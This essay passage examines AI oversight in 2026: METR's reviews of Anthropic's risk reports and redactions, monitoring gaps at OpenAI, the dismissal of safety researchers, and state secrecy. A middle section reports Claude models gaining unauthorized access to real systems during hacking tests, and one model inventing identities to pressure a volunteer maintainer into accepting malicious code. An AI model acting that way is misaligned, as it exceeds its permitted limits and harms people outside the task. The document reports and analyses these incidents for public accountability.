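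The information reached people who could act on it before it reached the public. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive US networks to switch quickly. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing but could not share the details. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government also briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Outsiders cannot repeat this independent check because the companies are withholding their methods.

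They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether one company warned the other or the government put them in touch.

The secrecy is easy to defend in this case, because publishing the methods would help attackers before most organizations had switched. A single project would have had the same reason for secrecy, but one team's discovery would have been weaker evidence that others could make it too. When two companies find similar weaknesses within months of each other, a third developer will probably find them as well, especially if it uses similar methods. Anthropic and OpenAI hint at this when they warn that American labs "are not the only research labs".

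A government that ran the only project might also be tempted to keep such a weakness secret and use it for spying. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. In 2017 criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2026 the NSA chose to promote the fix. That decision was probably easier because two companies already knew about the weaknesses, but no public evidence shows how the agency made it.

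### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The research group METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims several times. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

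Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Reassurance based on limited abilities will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

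Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public got METR's conclusion, though not the examples behind it.

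In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get much more access than before, similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

For the next assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been up to late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right of redaction to withhold most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public could therefore check less of the evidence, even though greater access had improved it.

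What a company chooses to publish can change the impression readers get. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

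Anthropic made the redactions mainly because of competition. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up their research. This is a reasonable concern about safety as well as profit, because publishing such methods could intensify the race. A merged American project would no longer need to hide these details from American competitors, but it would still want to hide them from China, so the public might see no more than it does now.

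METR's work also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In Gan's model, the share that companies devote to safety greatly affects the risk of catastrophe, so this would have been one of the most useful figures to verify. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined.

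Other reviews show both the value of outside checks and the difficulty of following them up. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's model automating research was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported it doing so in any key field. The lack of reports was evidence only because customers were using the model, so it would not be evidence about a model that a project kept secret. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production systems, but that METR has not verified this.

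METR can also look for patterns across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. An outside group can compare several companies without giving any of them a competitor's secrets, which may be more practical than asking the companies to inspect one another.

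### Break-ins during safety tests

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One outside partner built all the tests.

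Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, its staff noticed a group that the search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic might not have found then if it had not been preparing to share transcripts with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

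The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Bot Mutiny, the model invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access but no longer does.

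The institute published an account of this failure on August 4, showing that a government body will sometimes disclose its own mistakes. But the institute tests models instead of building them, so the disclosure did not put a product or a military program of its own at risk.

The companies' disclosures also brought in a regulator. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Unlike METR, a regulator can require companies to answer. But if voluntary disclosure leads to an investigation, the next company that discovers a break-in has a reason not to disclose it.

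American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. California instead makes reporting compulsory, and has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. But a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so the law may not cover most break-ins during tests.

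If the US government took over the American companies and ran the work as a defense program, the European Commission would probably lose its access, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning, and the third was Jasmine Wang. All three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

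Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information even when it works with an outside evaluator, and researchers could break those rules while raising a legitimate concern. The public hasn't seen what the researchers sent METR, so it can't judge how serious the breach was. The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff may matter more. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who don't know what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably tell it less.

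California's frontier AI law might not have protected them even if they were right about the risk. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, if they have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the danger, but not reports to METR. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but those reports go to the company's own staff.

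A narrow fix would be to add approved evaluators to that list. Companies could also agree in writing on what employees may tell an evaluator and give every employee a copy.

In this case management was the obstacle, and a merger would not remove it. A researcher dismissed from a national project would also have no American competitor to join, and the courts might not help one who lost a security clearance for disagreeing. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would therefore need a separate power to protect a critic's clearance.

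### Secrecy in a state project

Opponents of a national project object that it would classify its failures along with its technical secrets. The US nuclear program is good evidence for this concern. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on people that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The order was meant to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, not to keep weapon designs from an enemy.

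Courts can find it hard to tell whether an organization is withholding information to protect security or to hide its mistakes. In 1948 a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. Some of their widows sued, but the Air Force refused to release its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the plane lacked heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires.

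Supporters of a national project can reply that inspectors with security clearances would see more than outsiders do now. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Inspectors with a legal right of entry could run unreleased models themselves and check how the project divided its computing power. They also wouldn't have to worry about losing access if they criticized the project.

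The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the advisory board for American nuclear weapons sites, works roughly this way. Its staff have clearances, some of them are stationed at the sites, and it regularly publishes reports on problems it can discuss without revealing secrets. Secrecy about a technology is therefore compatible with some openness about accidents. In 2018, however, the Department of Energy issued an order restricting what the board could see, and Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal rights.

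Cleared inspectors are a good answer to the objection only if they report to someone outside the project. If they reported to the president who had ordered the project to beat China, they might know about a danger but be unable to stop the work or tell anyone else. Congress could appoint them instead, and an international project could use inspectors from several member countries.

The government could also send inspectors with security clearances into separate companies and give them the same right to run unreleased models. Outsiders would then have the access that supporters of a national project promise, and the companies could still test each other's products and hire each other's critics.
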